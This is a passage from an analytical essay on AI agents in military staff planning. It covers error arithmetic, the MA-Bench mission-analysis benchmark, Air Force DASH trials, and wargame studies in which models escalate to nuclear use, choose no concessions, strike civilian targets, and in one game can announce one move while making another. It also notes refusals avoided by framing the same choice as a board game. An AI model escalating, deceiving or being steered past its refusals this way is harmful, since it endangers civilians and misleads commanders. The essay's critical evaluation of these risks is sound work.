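The *Networked Staff* keeps today's sections but makes them smaller and gives each its own agent. At the river, the intelligence agent would send its estimate of the enemy directly to the artillery agent, which would propose targets and check ammunition. People review the results before the commander sees them. The design can fail if the links between agents break, and the reviews may slow it down. A mistaken estimate would also quickly reach every connected section.

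In the *Relational Staff*, several teams of agents each run the whole planning process in seconds, and the commander chooses among their plans. One team might plan a crossing at the old bridge while another plans one at the northern bend. Jensen and Strohmeyer see the commander as the weak point, because an inexperienced one will not know what to ask the teams. Competition should expose some errors, but if the teams all use the same model and the same intelligence report, they may agree on something false.

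In the *Adaptive Staff*, a small human staff works with a planning agent, while operations agents adjust the plan for supplies, unit readiness and the enemy's likely routes. The operations agents send their changes back to the planning agent and the staff. This loop can correct an early mistake when new information contradicts it, but it can also make the mistake harder to remove if the agents keep treating an old assumption in the plan as fact.

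The Adaptive Staff came out best in the study. Officers helped to develop and test the designs in three workshops, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did the scoring, using three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a missile and air strike, and a landing. All three models rated the same design highest. Their agreement is only weak evidence for the design, because they were trained on much of the same text and probably have similar biases about what a modern organisation should look like. No real staff has shown in combat that the design works better. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for a large programme of experiments before the military settles on a design.

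### How small errors add up

All these designs pass work through a series of steps. Even when each step is quite reliable, the whole series may not be. Suppose a plan needs ten steps and each is right 98% of the time:

0.98¹⁰ = 0.82, so all ten steps are right **82%** of the time

Now add a checker that catches 70% of the errors at each step. The chance of an error getting through falls from 2% to 0.6%:

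0.994¹⁰ = 0.94, or **94%**

The checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks, though, especially if both run on the same model. If half of all errors are ones it cannot see, and it catches 70% of the rest, it catches only 35% overall. The chance of an error getting through is then 1.3% per step:

0.987¹⁰ = 0.88, or **88%**

Shared blind spots therefore cut the checker's benefit by about half. A different kind of checker, such as IFPV's rule-based Validator or a simulator, should share fewer of them. Without a checker, each step would have to be right 99.9% of the time for the whole series to succeed 99% of the time.

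The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, any error spoils the plan, and later steps never correct earlier errors. It also assumes that the checker performs equally well at every step, every error it catches is fixed correctly, and it never rejects good work. None of these assumptions is quite true. Many errors in staff work are harmless, and a human planner or a later agent will often notice that a number looks odd.

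The most important assumption is that the errors are independent. If they all had one cause instead, such as a misread order, the ten steps would be right or wrong together, and the plan would succeed more often, 98% of the time. But the failures would be much harder to notice, because the fuel estimate, the artillery plan and the timetable would all agree with one another, having been based on the same misreading. Real planning systems probably fall somewhere between these two extremes.

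False alarms also waste staff time. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct work. If two of 100 steps contained errors, it would catch 1.4 of them on average and reject 4.9 correct steps, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. A brigade staff with twelve hours to produce an order cannot investigate many false warnings.

### Long tasks and reliable tasks

Measurements also suggest that the tasks AI agents can complete reliably are much shorter than those they can complete some of the time. METR, a research organisation that tests agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a given chance of success. In November 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes.

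If the model were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or roughly 93 minutes. The measured 80% horizon is much lower, so success depends on more than the length of the task. The model fails at some fairly short tasks and completes some long ones.

Newer models can do longer tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. A headquarters would still care more about the 80% horizon, and would probably want one at 95% or higher.

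METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so the numbers do not apply directly to military planning. A coding agent can often run the code and see an error message, but a planning agent gets no such message when it mistakes an assumption for a fact. But a plan can also work despite minor faults, which is not always true of a program. The estimates are better evidence of the gap between what agents can sometimes do and what they can do reliably than of how many hours of staff work they can handle.

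### Is there a mathematical limit?

Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, argued in a July 2025 paper that this unreliability is unavoidable for some tasks, according to a summary in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

Sikka's argument begins with the limited number of operations a language model performs for each token, or small piece of text. That number depends on the model's size and the length of the text, but not on how hard the question is. His next premise is the time-hierarchy theorem, a result in computer science. It proves that for any reasonable limit on computing time, some problems can't be solved by any program within that limit but can be solved by a program with somewhat more time. Some tasks therefore need more computation than a model can perform with the tokens it has. The model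 will answer anyway, and Sikka concludes that it will hallucinate. He advises extreme care wherever accuracy matters.

As a rough example, twenty convoys can cross one bridge in about 2.4 billion billion different orders. A model that performs a trillion operations per token and writes 500 tokens performs 500 trillion operations in total, far too few to examine every order once.

But no one would schedule the convoys that way. If the delay before each convoy depends only on which one crossed before it, a standard algorithm can find the best order in around 400 million steps. A simple rule of thumb might find a good enough order almost immediately. The theorem proves that very hard problems exist, but not that the brigade's problem is one of them. A model can also do more computation by writing out its working in more tokens, although no practical amount will be enough for every problem.

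Illia Pashkov, who founded an AI company, gave Defense One a more practical reply. He said he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. That speed doesn't address Sikka's argument, which is about accuracy. Pashkov also warned about confident agents that run without a log or a responsible human.

A better reply is that an agent can hand the hard computation to other programs. It can pass the convoys to a scheduling program and the battle to a simulator, just as the training prototype leaves its routes to a route finder. Checking a plan is also often easier than making one. A short program can confirm that no two convoys use the bridge at once, even if finding the best timetable takes a long time. I think this answers the theorem, because the limit applies only to what the model itself computes, not to what its tools compute.

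The model still has to translate the staff's question into inputs the tool can use. Breaking Defense (2025) describes GenWar, a wargaming system in which a chatbot turns a plain-English request into inputs for a detailed combat simulation. This takes minutes instead of months, but the chatbot can hallucinate. Such errors are ordinary misreadings, which Sikka's theorem does not explain because the translation needs little computation. If an input is wrong, even an accurate simulator will produce results based on that error.

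Running the simulator many times does not help with this. Suppose the agent enters the enemy reserve's arrival time as six hours, and the plan succeeds in 90% of 1,000 runs. The statistical margin of error is only about two percentage points, so the result looks precise. But suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the reserve needs only four hours, in which case the plan succeeds 30% of the time. The real chance of success is then:

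2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = **70%**

All 1,000 runs contain the same assumption, and another 10,000 would only make the wrong answer look more exact.

It would help if the software showed the planner every important input and where it came from before a run, and if it varied the doubtful inputs automatically. But the number of simulations grows quickly with each added input. Ten assumptions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, or about 59 million simulations at 1,000 runs per combination. The staff would have to choose the few assumptions worth varying, and to do that they would need to know which entries in the record were assumptions.

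## How well models plan in tests

A staff that relies on an agent's reading of an order needs to know how much the agent tends to leave out and how often it mistakes an assumption for a fact. Little public research covers this. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, only about 2% of studies that benchmark language models concern defence, and most of those deal with cyberattacks or biosecurity. *MA-Bench*, the mission-analysis test from October 2026, is probably the most thorough exception. The best-known trials with people are a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH.

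### Ten crises and 1,257 requirements

The crises in *MA-Bench* are fictional but use real countries and geography. In one, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The staff also has orders to prepare plans for regime change. It must keep these plans separate from the protection of civilians so that Cuba, Russia and China cannot present the operation as an invasion.

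Each model receives the packet for one crisis and a prompt listing twelve things to cover, including tasks, assumptions, risks and the decisions the commander will face. It then writes a brief of up to 3,000 words, which is about the length of a real one, according to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. The test discards any text beyond that limit.

Planning experts wrote between 74 and 170 yes-or-no requirements for each crisis, 1,257 in all. Of these, 1,100 describe something the brief should contain, and the other 157 describe a specific mistake, such as treating an accusation against an Iranian proxy as confirmed when the intelligence summary reports it with only moderate confidence.

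The experts also recorded how a planner would reach each answer. For 400 requirements, the answer is explicit in a single document. Another 406 need facts from several places, and 451 need an inference that isn't in any document.

Twenty models wrote at least three briefs for each crisis. Another language model, GPT-5.6, judged every brief against the requirements without access to the packet.

### How the scoring works

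A critically important point is worth 9, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A wrong move costs 5, or 9 if it is critical. The score is:

S = (weight of required points met − weight of wrong moves made) / weight of all required points

A perfect brief scores 1, and a brief with more wrong moves than good points can score below zero.

Suppose an expert wrote four required points for the river crossing: the deadline at hour 48 (9), the ban on shelling the hospital (5), the mines on the approach road (5) and the age of the river survey (2). An agent's brief covers the first two. It also presents the enemy reserve's six-hour arrival time as a fact, which the expert listed as a critical wrong move. Its score is:

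(9 + 5 − 9) / (9 + 5 + 5 + 2) = 5/21 = **0.24**

Without the wrong move it would score 14/21, or **0.67**.

A wrong move affects the score far less in the real test, where the required points for an average crisis total about 720. One critical wrong move lowers the score by little more than 0.01, so two briefs can score almost the same even if one gives the commander dangerously false information. The number of wrong moves should therefore have its own column.

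### What the models left out

| Model | Requirements right | Score | Wrong moves per brief | Critical ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 0.57 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 0.54 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 0.51 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 56% | 0.51 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 0.49 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B (lowest score) | 38% | 0.30 | 4.5 | 2.1 |

The second column counts avoiding a mistake as meeting a requirement. Muse Spark's briefs contained 59% of the required points. Scores are uncertain by about ±0.08, so the order of neighbouring models is not very reliable, but the gap between the top and bottom models is real.

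Claude Fable 5.1 instead lost marks because its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence, including all five on one crisis, with no message to explain why. A headquarters would want to know which crises trigger such a filter before it has to plan for one of them.

Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs included 58% of the points stated in a single document, 49% of those that required several facts, and 33% of those that required an inference. Models found 72% of the points about constraints, but only 31% of those about what information the commander needs before deciding and 38% of those about when decisions will be due and which places to watch.

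In the river example, a model with this profile would probably list the ban on shelling the hospital. It might well miss that the commander has to choose between the bridge and the northern bend by a certain hour, and needs a new river-gauge reading before then.

About 60% of the missed points were outright omissions, 8% were incomplete, and fewer than 2% were wrong or unsupported. The sorting relied on keywords in the judge's explanations and could not classify the other 28%. On these figures, an average brief has about 36 omissions and about four wrong moves.

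One of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian shows how hard omissions are to notice. The packet names seven partner governments in one table. The brief cites that part of the packet three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". An officer who checked the citations would find them all correct and still not know which embassies to call. The brief also lists the Cuban government's weaknesses in one section and calls for the release of evidence of the killings in another, but it never explains how protecting civilians would weaken that government.

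The test's design somewhat exaggerates this pattern. Most requirements are for a point to be present, so most failures will be omissions. The judge also cannot see the packet, so it will miss an invented fact unless a requirement happens to cover it. Omission is clearly a very common failure in planning, and probably the main one, but *MA-Bench* cannot show that invention is rare.

The main models averaged between 3.1 and 5.0 wrong moves per brief. They made 27% of the mistakes that the experts had listed. In the section on known facts, where a staff most needs to keep out unconfirmed reports, they made 44% of the listed mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves but ranked only fifth on the overall score, so a higher overall score does not necessarily mean fewer wrong moves.

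### More effort and more space

More reasoning hardly improved the models' scores. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran five models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. GPT-6 Astra used an average of 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 3,533 at high effort, but its score rose only from 0.459 to 0.467. The largest gain among the five models was 0.08.

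Removing the word limit helped more, raising the average score by about 0.10 and moving Claude Opus 5 from third to first with 0.70. Some omissions therefore happen because a model has identified a point but has no room for it. But GPT-6 Astra needed about 7,000 words, three times its usual length, to gain 0.08.

The limit also cut the endings off many briefs, including 27 of Claude Opus 5's 30. Briefs that stayed within the limit were also weak on decisions and information needs, so the missing endings do not explain the poor results in those areas.

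### How far to trust the grades

Four trained military planners graded a sample of 190 verdicts and often disagreed. Their kappa score was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split evenly in 26 cases. The judge matched the majority in 78% of the rest, and counting it as a fifth grader lowered kappa only slightly, to 0.41.

Judges from two other companies ranked the models in nearly the same order, and none of the three judges favoured its own company's models by more than 0.03. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, at least for models whose scores are far apart, but any single verdict is much less reliable.

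The judge's verdicts are least reliable on wrong moves. In the sample, a majority of the planners agreed on 42 of these items. They found the mistake in about seven, while the judge found it in about 19. Confusing wording caused part of the disagreement, because a "pass" on these items meant that the brief had made the mistake. The team corrected thirteen items before the real grading began, but the true number of wrong moves may still be lower than three to five per brief.

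*MA-Bench* also has no human baseline. The planners graded briefs but did not write any, because a brief at this level takes a planning team a week or more. A human team might meet 50% of the requirements or 80%, so it is unclear whether a model that meets 62% would improve a headquarters' work. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not yet shown that a higher score means a better mission analysis.

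Each model worked from a single prompt, so the results may understate what a team of agents could do. In *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025), models wrote reports on simulated battles, either from one instruction or in several steps with tools for charts and calculations. Human raters preferred the stepwise version for all five kinds of report. For reports that reconstructed a battle from its records, the largest model's average mark rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of ten. This is weak evidence about planning, because there were only three raters, a fifth of the mark was for layout, and writing up a finished battle is in some ways easier than planning one.

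*MA-Bench* has four authors, three of whom work for Scale AI. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon raised the value of its agreement with Scale fivefold in May 2026. Poor results for single models could help sell a system of several agents, but the paper does not test Scale's own product. Muse Spark, the top model, comes from Meta, which has invested in Scale. The Google model that regraded the briefs also ranked Muse Spark first, so bias in the judging is unlikely to explain the result. The team has published the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so outsiders can check them.

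### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In each Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), Air Force operators and software developers work together for about two weeks on one kind of decision. The first sprint took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*. The Air Force claimed that AI made planning seven times faster in that sprint, with no more mistakes than people made.

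In the second sprint, six companies and an Air Force team each built a tool to recommend a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account from September 2025, that the tools gave recommendations in less than ten seconds. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer would need more than 100 hours to check all the solutions from one of these tools at one minute each.

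The size of the tools' speed advantage depends on what is counted. Major General Robert Claude, who helps to run the wider programme, told reporters that human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the tools produced ten in about eight seconds, which makes the wait for a set of options 120 times shorter. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) compared options per second and got a factor of 400. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads DASH, gave a factor of 16.

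Claude also warned that some of the fast options were not completely viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. Henley says the tools are as accurate as humans. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. It is encouraging that the fix was so small, but somebody had to check the recommendations to find the fault.

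In the third sprint, held in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a disabled navy ship. The tools worked on the same problems. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the humans took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

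Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up all the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

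The comparison also sets the best tool against human performance in general. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the other tools' results, the number of options scored or the test for "viable". If six tools had the same underlying quality, the best of them would still look better than average by luck, especially in a short experiment. Claude's example of a subtle mistake involved weather, but weather entered the third sprint only when the organisers manually announced a closed airfield or a delay.

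The third sprint is still decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can beat unprepared people on a short, clearly stated problem. It is much weaker evidence about an experienced staff doing familiar work. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in his team's model for reaching an executable plan. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and found them a good starting point.

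Later experiments have combined more tools. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week trial that combined services from earlier sprints and tested them on problems spanning air, space, sea, cyber and ground. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. In another sprint, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, a Space Force officer led a joint crew, and researchers collected data on the operators' workload. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* also describes the sprint's government-owned orchestration software, which runs competing companies' tools in one place.

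### A student trial and the 36% claim

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a small trial of mission analysis, the step that *MA-Bench* covers but DASH did not test. Fourteen students worked through a scenario by hand in about five hours, or about 70 person-hours. Two others built agents on Palantir's Vantage platform and finished in two hours, or four person-hours, including one hour setting up the agents.

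The agents' problem and mission statements were clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the human versions. Clear writing is among language models' greatest strengths, but *MA-Bench* does not score it. Because the trial had only one team on each side, it is weak evidence about how complete the agents' analysis is, though it is good evidence that they can save a lot of labour.

According to a notice in *Media Monitor* about Scale AI's e-book, planners analysed missions 36% faster with AI agents, and the quality of their work equalled or exceeded that of control groups. The notice credits independent testing by "a leading defense research organization", but no published study with this result has been found, so for now it remains a vendor's claim.

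"36% faster" is ambiguous. A five-hour task would take 3.2 hours if it means 36% less time, or about 3.7 hours if it means 36% more work per hour. Either is believable, and a smaller gain than in the student trial. If the test really had control groups and graded quality, it would be better evidence than most of what is public, and Scale could resolve these questions by releasing it. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a paper aimed at NATO governments, describes such agents as "already proven" in American pilots but leaves the operational evidence to later papers.

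### How a fast draft can leave so much out

The speed gains and the omissions can both be real because the tests measure different things. The DASH organisers checked whether a tool's options would work, using problems and data that people had already prepared. *MA-Bench* measures how much of the information a staff needs is carried over from a long, messy packet into the brief. An aircraft could fly a DASH option even if the analysis behind the mission had left out a hospital.

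Most speed figures also cover only the time taken to produce a draft, not the time spent checking it. Suppose an agent reads a brigade's 40,000-word packet and writes the mission analysis in ten minutes instead of five hours. The commander needs 100 points from the packet, and the brief contains 59 of them, the share that the best model managed. If an officer then spent an hour checking every statement in the brief and found no errors, the other 41 points would still be missing.

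Somebody has to read the packet to find the other 41. At 250 words a minute, that takes two hours and 40 minutes and brings the total to three hours and 50 minutes. The staff has then saved a little over an hour, rather than the almost five hours it seemed to have saved. It could keep the whole saving by skipping the reading, but the gaps would remain. Four officers could divide the packet and finish in 40 minutes, but then none of them would see the facts that matter only in combination.

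Asking for several drafts may recover some of the missing points. Another of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian named all seven governments, so some omissions vary between attempts. If two drafts each contained 59 of the 100 points and their omissions were independent, together they would contain about 83. Two drafts from one model probably share many omissions, especially of points that need an inference, so the real gain would be smaller.

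The agent could also write a long version for the staff to search and a short one for the commander. At 250 words a minute, a 7,000-word version takes 28 minutes to read, far less than the packet. Using a checklist from doctrine is quicker still, but it can only show whether the section on partners is missing, not whether that section names them. To catch omissions like that, an officer who has read the packet could list its ten most important points before opening the agent's brief, then check which ones the brief lacks.

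## How models behave in simulated crises

An agent's preference for force is harder to notice than a hospital missing from its brief, which an officer who has read the source material can catch. Suppose a brigade's agent ranks three ways of dealing with guns in an orchard and puts the heaviest bombardment first. That may be the right choice in this case. The staff would have reason to worry if the agent nearly always put the heaviest option first, even when waiting an hour would work as well, but they couldn't tell that from a single plan.

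A model can pick up a preference for certain actions from the text it learned from, or from later training meant to improve its answers, without anyone intending it. Researchers look for such preferences by giving a model the same invented crisis and list of actions many times and counting how often it picks each action. Then they change one detail, such as the name of the country, and count again.

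In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models run invented nations. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a US–China crisis to both models and national security experts. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Those models are long out of date, but the comparison with experts still matters because the later studies have no human players.

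### Unlawful and harmful targets

For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall had three older models each play out 30 runs of a crisis fought largely from the air. In each run, one model controlled all six countries for 14 turns and picked three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Half of the actions on the list were strikes, with five each on military targets, civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, which serve both civilians and armies.

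| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Deliberate strikes on civilian targets break the law of armed conflict, so even the lowest figure here is too high for a headquarters. Still, the models mostly avoided these targets. Each run has 252 choices (six countries making three choices on each of 14 turns), and a program that picked at random would hit civilian targets about 42 times. It would hit dual-use targets just as often, but the models avoided those much less. Llama struck civilian targets in significantly more runs than GPT-4o or Gemini did, but the difference between those two could be due to chance.

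Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three historical attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Agents that keep revising a plan might also move toward deadlier strikes, but each country faced five copies of the same model, and part of the rise may come from copies responding to one another's strikes. Drinkall also acknowledges that the models may have been more likely to attack because half the actions on their list were strikes.

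Mavi and colleagues (2025) tested legal judgement another way, by giving models unlawful orders to see whether they refused. Drinkall considers this useful but too narrow. A model might refuse an order to shell a hospital and still propose bombing the power station that supplies it. That bombing could be lawful or unlawful, depending on the military gain and the harm to patients.

### Nuclear crises between models

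In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

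At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

The rules made that threshold easy to cross. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a side with enough territory won. A model playing to win had to escalate further than its opponent, and any concession was likely to lose it territory. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence that these models would recommend nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

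Differences between models under the same rules are more informative, although there were only 21 games. Claude threatened a strategic strike in 64% of its games, GPT-5.2 in 36% and Gemini in 29%. In scenarios without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against the other two models. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

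All-out nuclear war happened three times in Payne's simulated games. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, under a rule that gave each nuclear action a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into total war. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* takes its title from this two-to-one ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule. The ratio is based on only three events and depends on accident odds that Payne set.

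Park and colleagues, who proposed the South Korean planning system, cite the same games as a sign that language models could help with military decisions. The games partly support this, because the models reasoned coherently about their opponents and often predicted them well, but the models also escalated while doing so.

### Newer models as advisers

No published study seems to have rerun Payne's game with models released in 2026. The closest is Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, which tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model advised the only country with nuclear weapons in a ten-round contest. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds, so the model made only one decision. A launch always won immediately, with no retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians.

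In one version, the country was far ahead and would win without a launch, but GPT-5.2 and three other models still recommended launching in all 30 English runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 53% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Opus 4.6 in none. When the country was about to lose, however, Opus recommended launching in 90% of runs. Testing Opus on either version alone would therefore have been very misleading.

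Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on a much wider range of problems. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. For each escalation prompt, the model recommended one of five actions to a named nuclear power: don't escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

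Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of these answers. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, recommended a launch in all 30 of Touchent's English runs where the country was far ahead, and recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues. A figure for how often a model uses or recommends nuclear weapons therefore means very little without the rules of the simulation.

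Models also gave different answers when Jensen and colleagues ran the same prompt five times and changed only the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### The same crisis in another country

Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran each model ten times in each region. The region made no clear difference to strikes on civilians. Gemini 2.5 struck dual-use targets 82% more often in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and Llama struck them 48% more often in Eastern Europe. Most of the other regional differences could be due to chance. This is weak evidence of regional bias, partly because there were few runs and the six countries were not given real names.

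Jensen and colleagues used real country names and found larger differences. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. North Korea had the highest share for every model except Claude.

These differences are not necessarily bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The models sometimes cited that promise when advising China. Jensen and colleagues point out that calling a difference a bias requires a neutral standard to compare it with, which they don't have.

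For a staff, the practical risk may be in wargaming, where an agent might play the enemy. If the agent escalates far more readily when playing one country than when playing another in the same position, the planners could prepare for a nuclear threat the real enemy would not make, or fail to prepare for one it would. An officer could check for this by swapping the country names and running the wargame again. If the moves change, someone who knows the enemy's doctrine would have to judge whether the change makes sense.

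### How well the findings survive the objections

The results can depend on how the prompt is worded. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear recommendations by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 4 for GPT-5.2. Most of the other models showed no significant change. Touchent found much larger effects. When Sonnet 4.6 advised the country that was far ahead, switching the prompt from English to Japanese cut its launch rate from 40% to zero. Keeping the prompt in English but telling the model to write all its analysis in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%.

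None of these percentages can therefore be treated as a fixed property of a model. The sensitivity is also a problem for a headquarters, because two officers who describe the same crisis differently may get different advice. Some differences between models are still detectable, at least within one test. Jensen and colleagues could tell 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models apart by their escalation answers, but the order of the models changed with the subject. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

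Payne and Drinkall cast their models as national leaders, but brigade staffs don't decide whether to start a nuclear war. Payne described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so some of the aggression came from the assigned role. Touchent and Jensen et al. instead cast the models as advisers, which is closer to staff work, and their results still differed enormously. Touchent's prompt told the adviser that its leaders expected to win, which may have affected the results more than the adviser role did. The instability and the differences between models therefore don't depend on playing a head of state. The nuclear rates are very weak evidence about ordinary staff work, and none of the four studies tested a task like choosing a river crossing.

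The hardest objection to settle is that nobody dies in a simulated crisis. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by the scholar John Emery that abstract, computer-assisted wargames tend to escalate because they hide the human consequences, which would affect human players too. Lamparth's study partly answers the objection, because its experts faced no real consequences either and the models could still be more aggressive than the experts. A model advising a real headquarters would also face no consequences from its advice, but it would read different text. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but did answer when the same choice appeared as a move in a board game. Models might therefore be more restrained in a real crisis than in these tests, or they might refuse to help just when a staff needs an answer. None of the studies covers GPT-6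 Astra or Claude Opus 5, both of which *MA-Bench* tested, so the behaviour of the newest models is even less certain.

### An agent that ranks options

A commander can reject the agent's first choice but cannot easily pick an option the agent didn't list. Payne's models chose none of the concessions available, and a staff agent with the same habit might never propose delaying the crossing or pulling a battalion back. The staff could require at least one restrained option in every list. The agent should also be free to combine options. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their prompts, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers, mostly to combine listed actions or attach conditions to one of them.

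The staff should also run the ranking more than once, with the options in a different order each time. Suppose the agent puts the bombardment first in 70% of runs and a night crossing first in the other 30%. A single run would look like a firm recommendation. The chance that five runs all agree is:

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17, or **17%**

Five runs would therefore reveal the disagreement about five times in six. Even if all five agreed, the advice could still be unsound. In tests by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

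The deadline is also worth changing, because almost every military order has one and GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's games only in the scenarios without one. If the agent prefers the bombardment only when the prompt mentions hour 48, the commander should know that and ask whether the shortage of time justifies the bombardment.

Making the agent state the expected civilian harm beside each option might also help. In Touchent's English-language runs where the country was far ahead, Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the other 17. The moral language may not have caused the restraint, and nobody seems to have tested whether asking for it would work. But the staff has to estimate the harm anyway, so the request would add little work.

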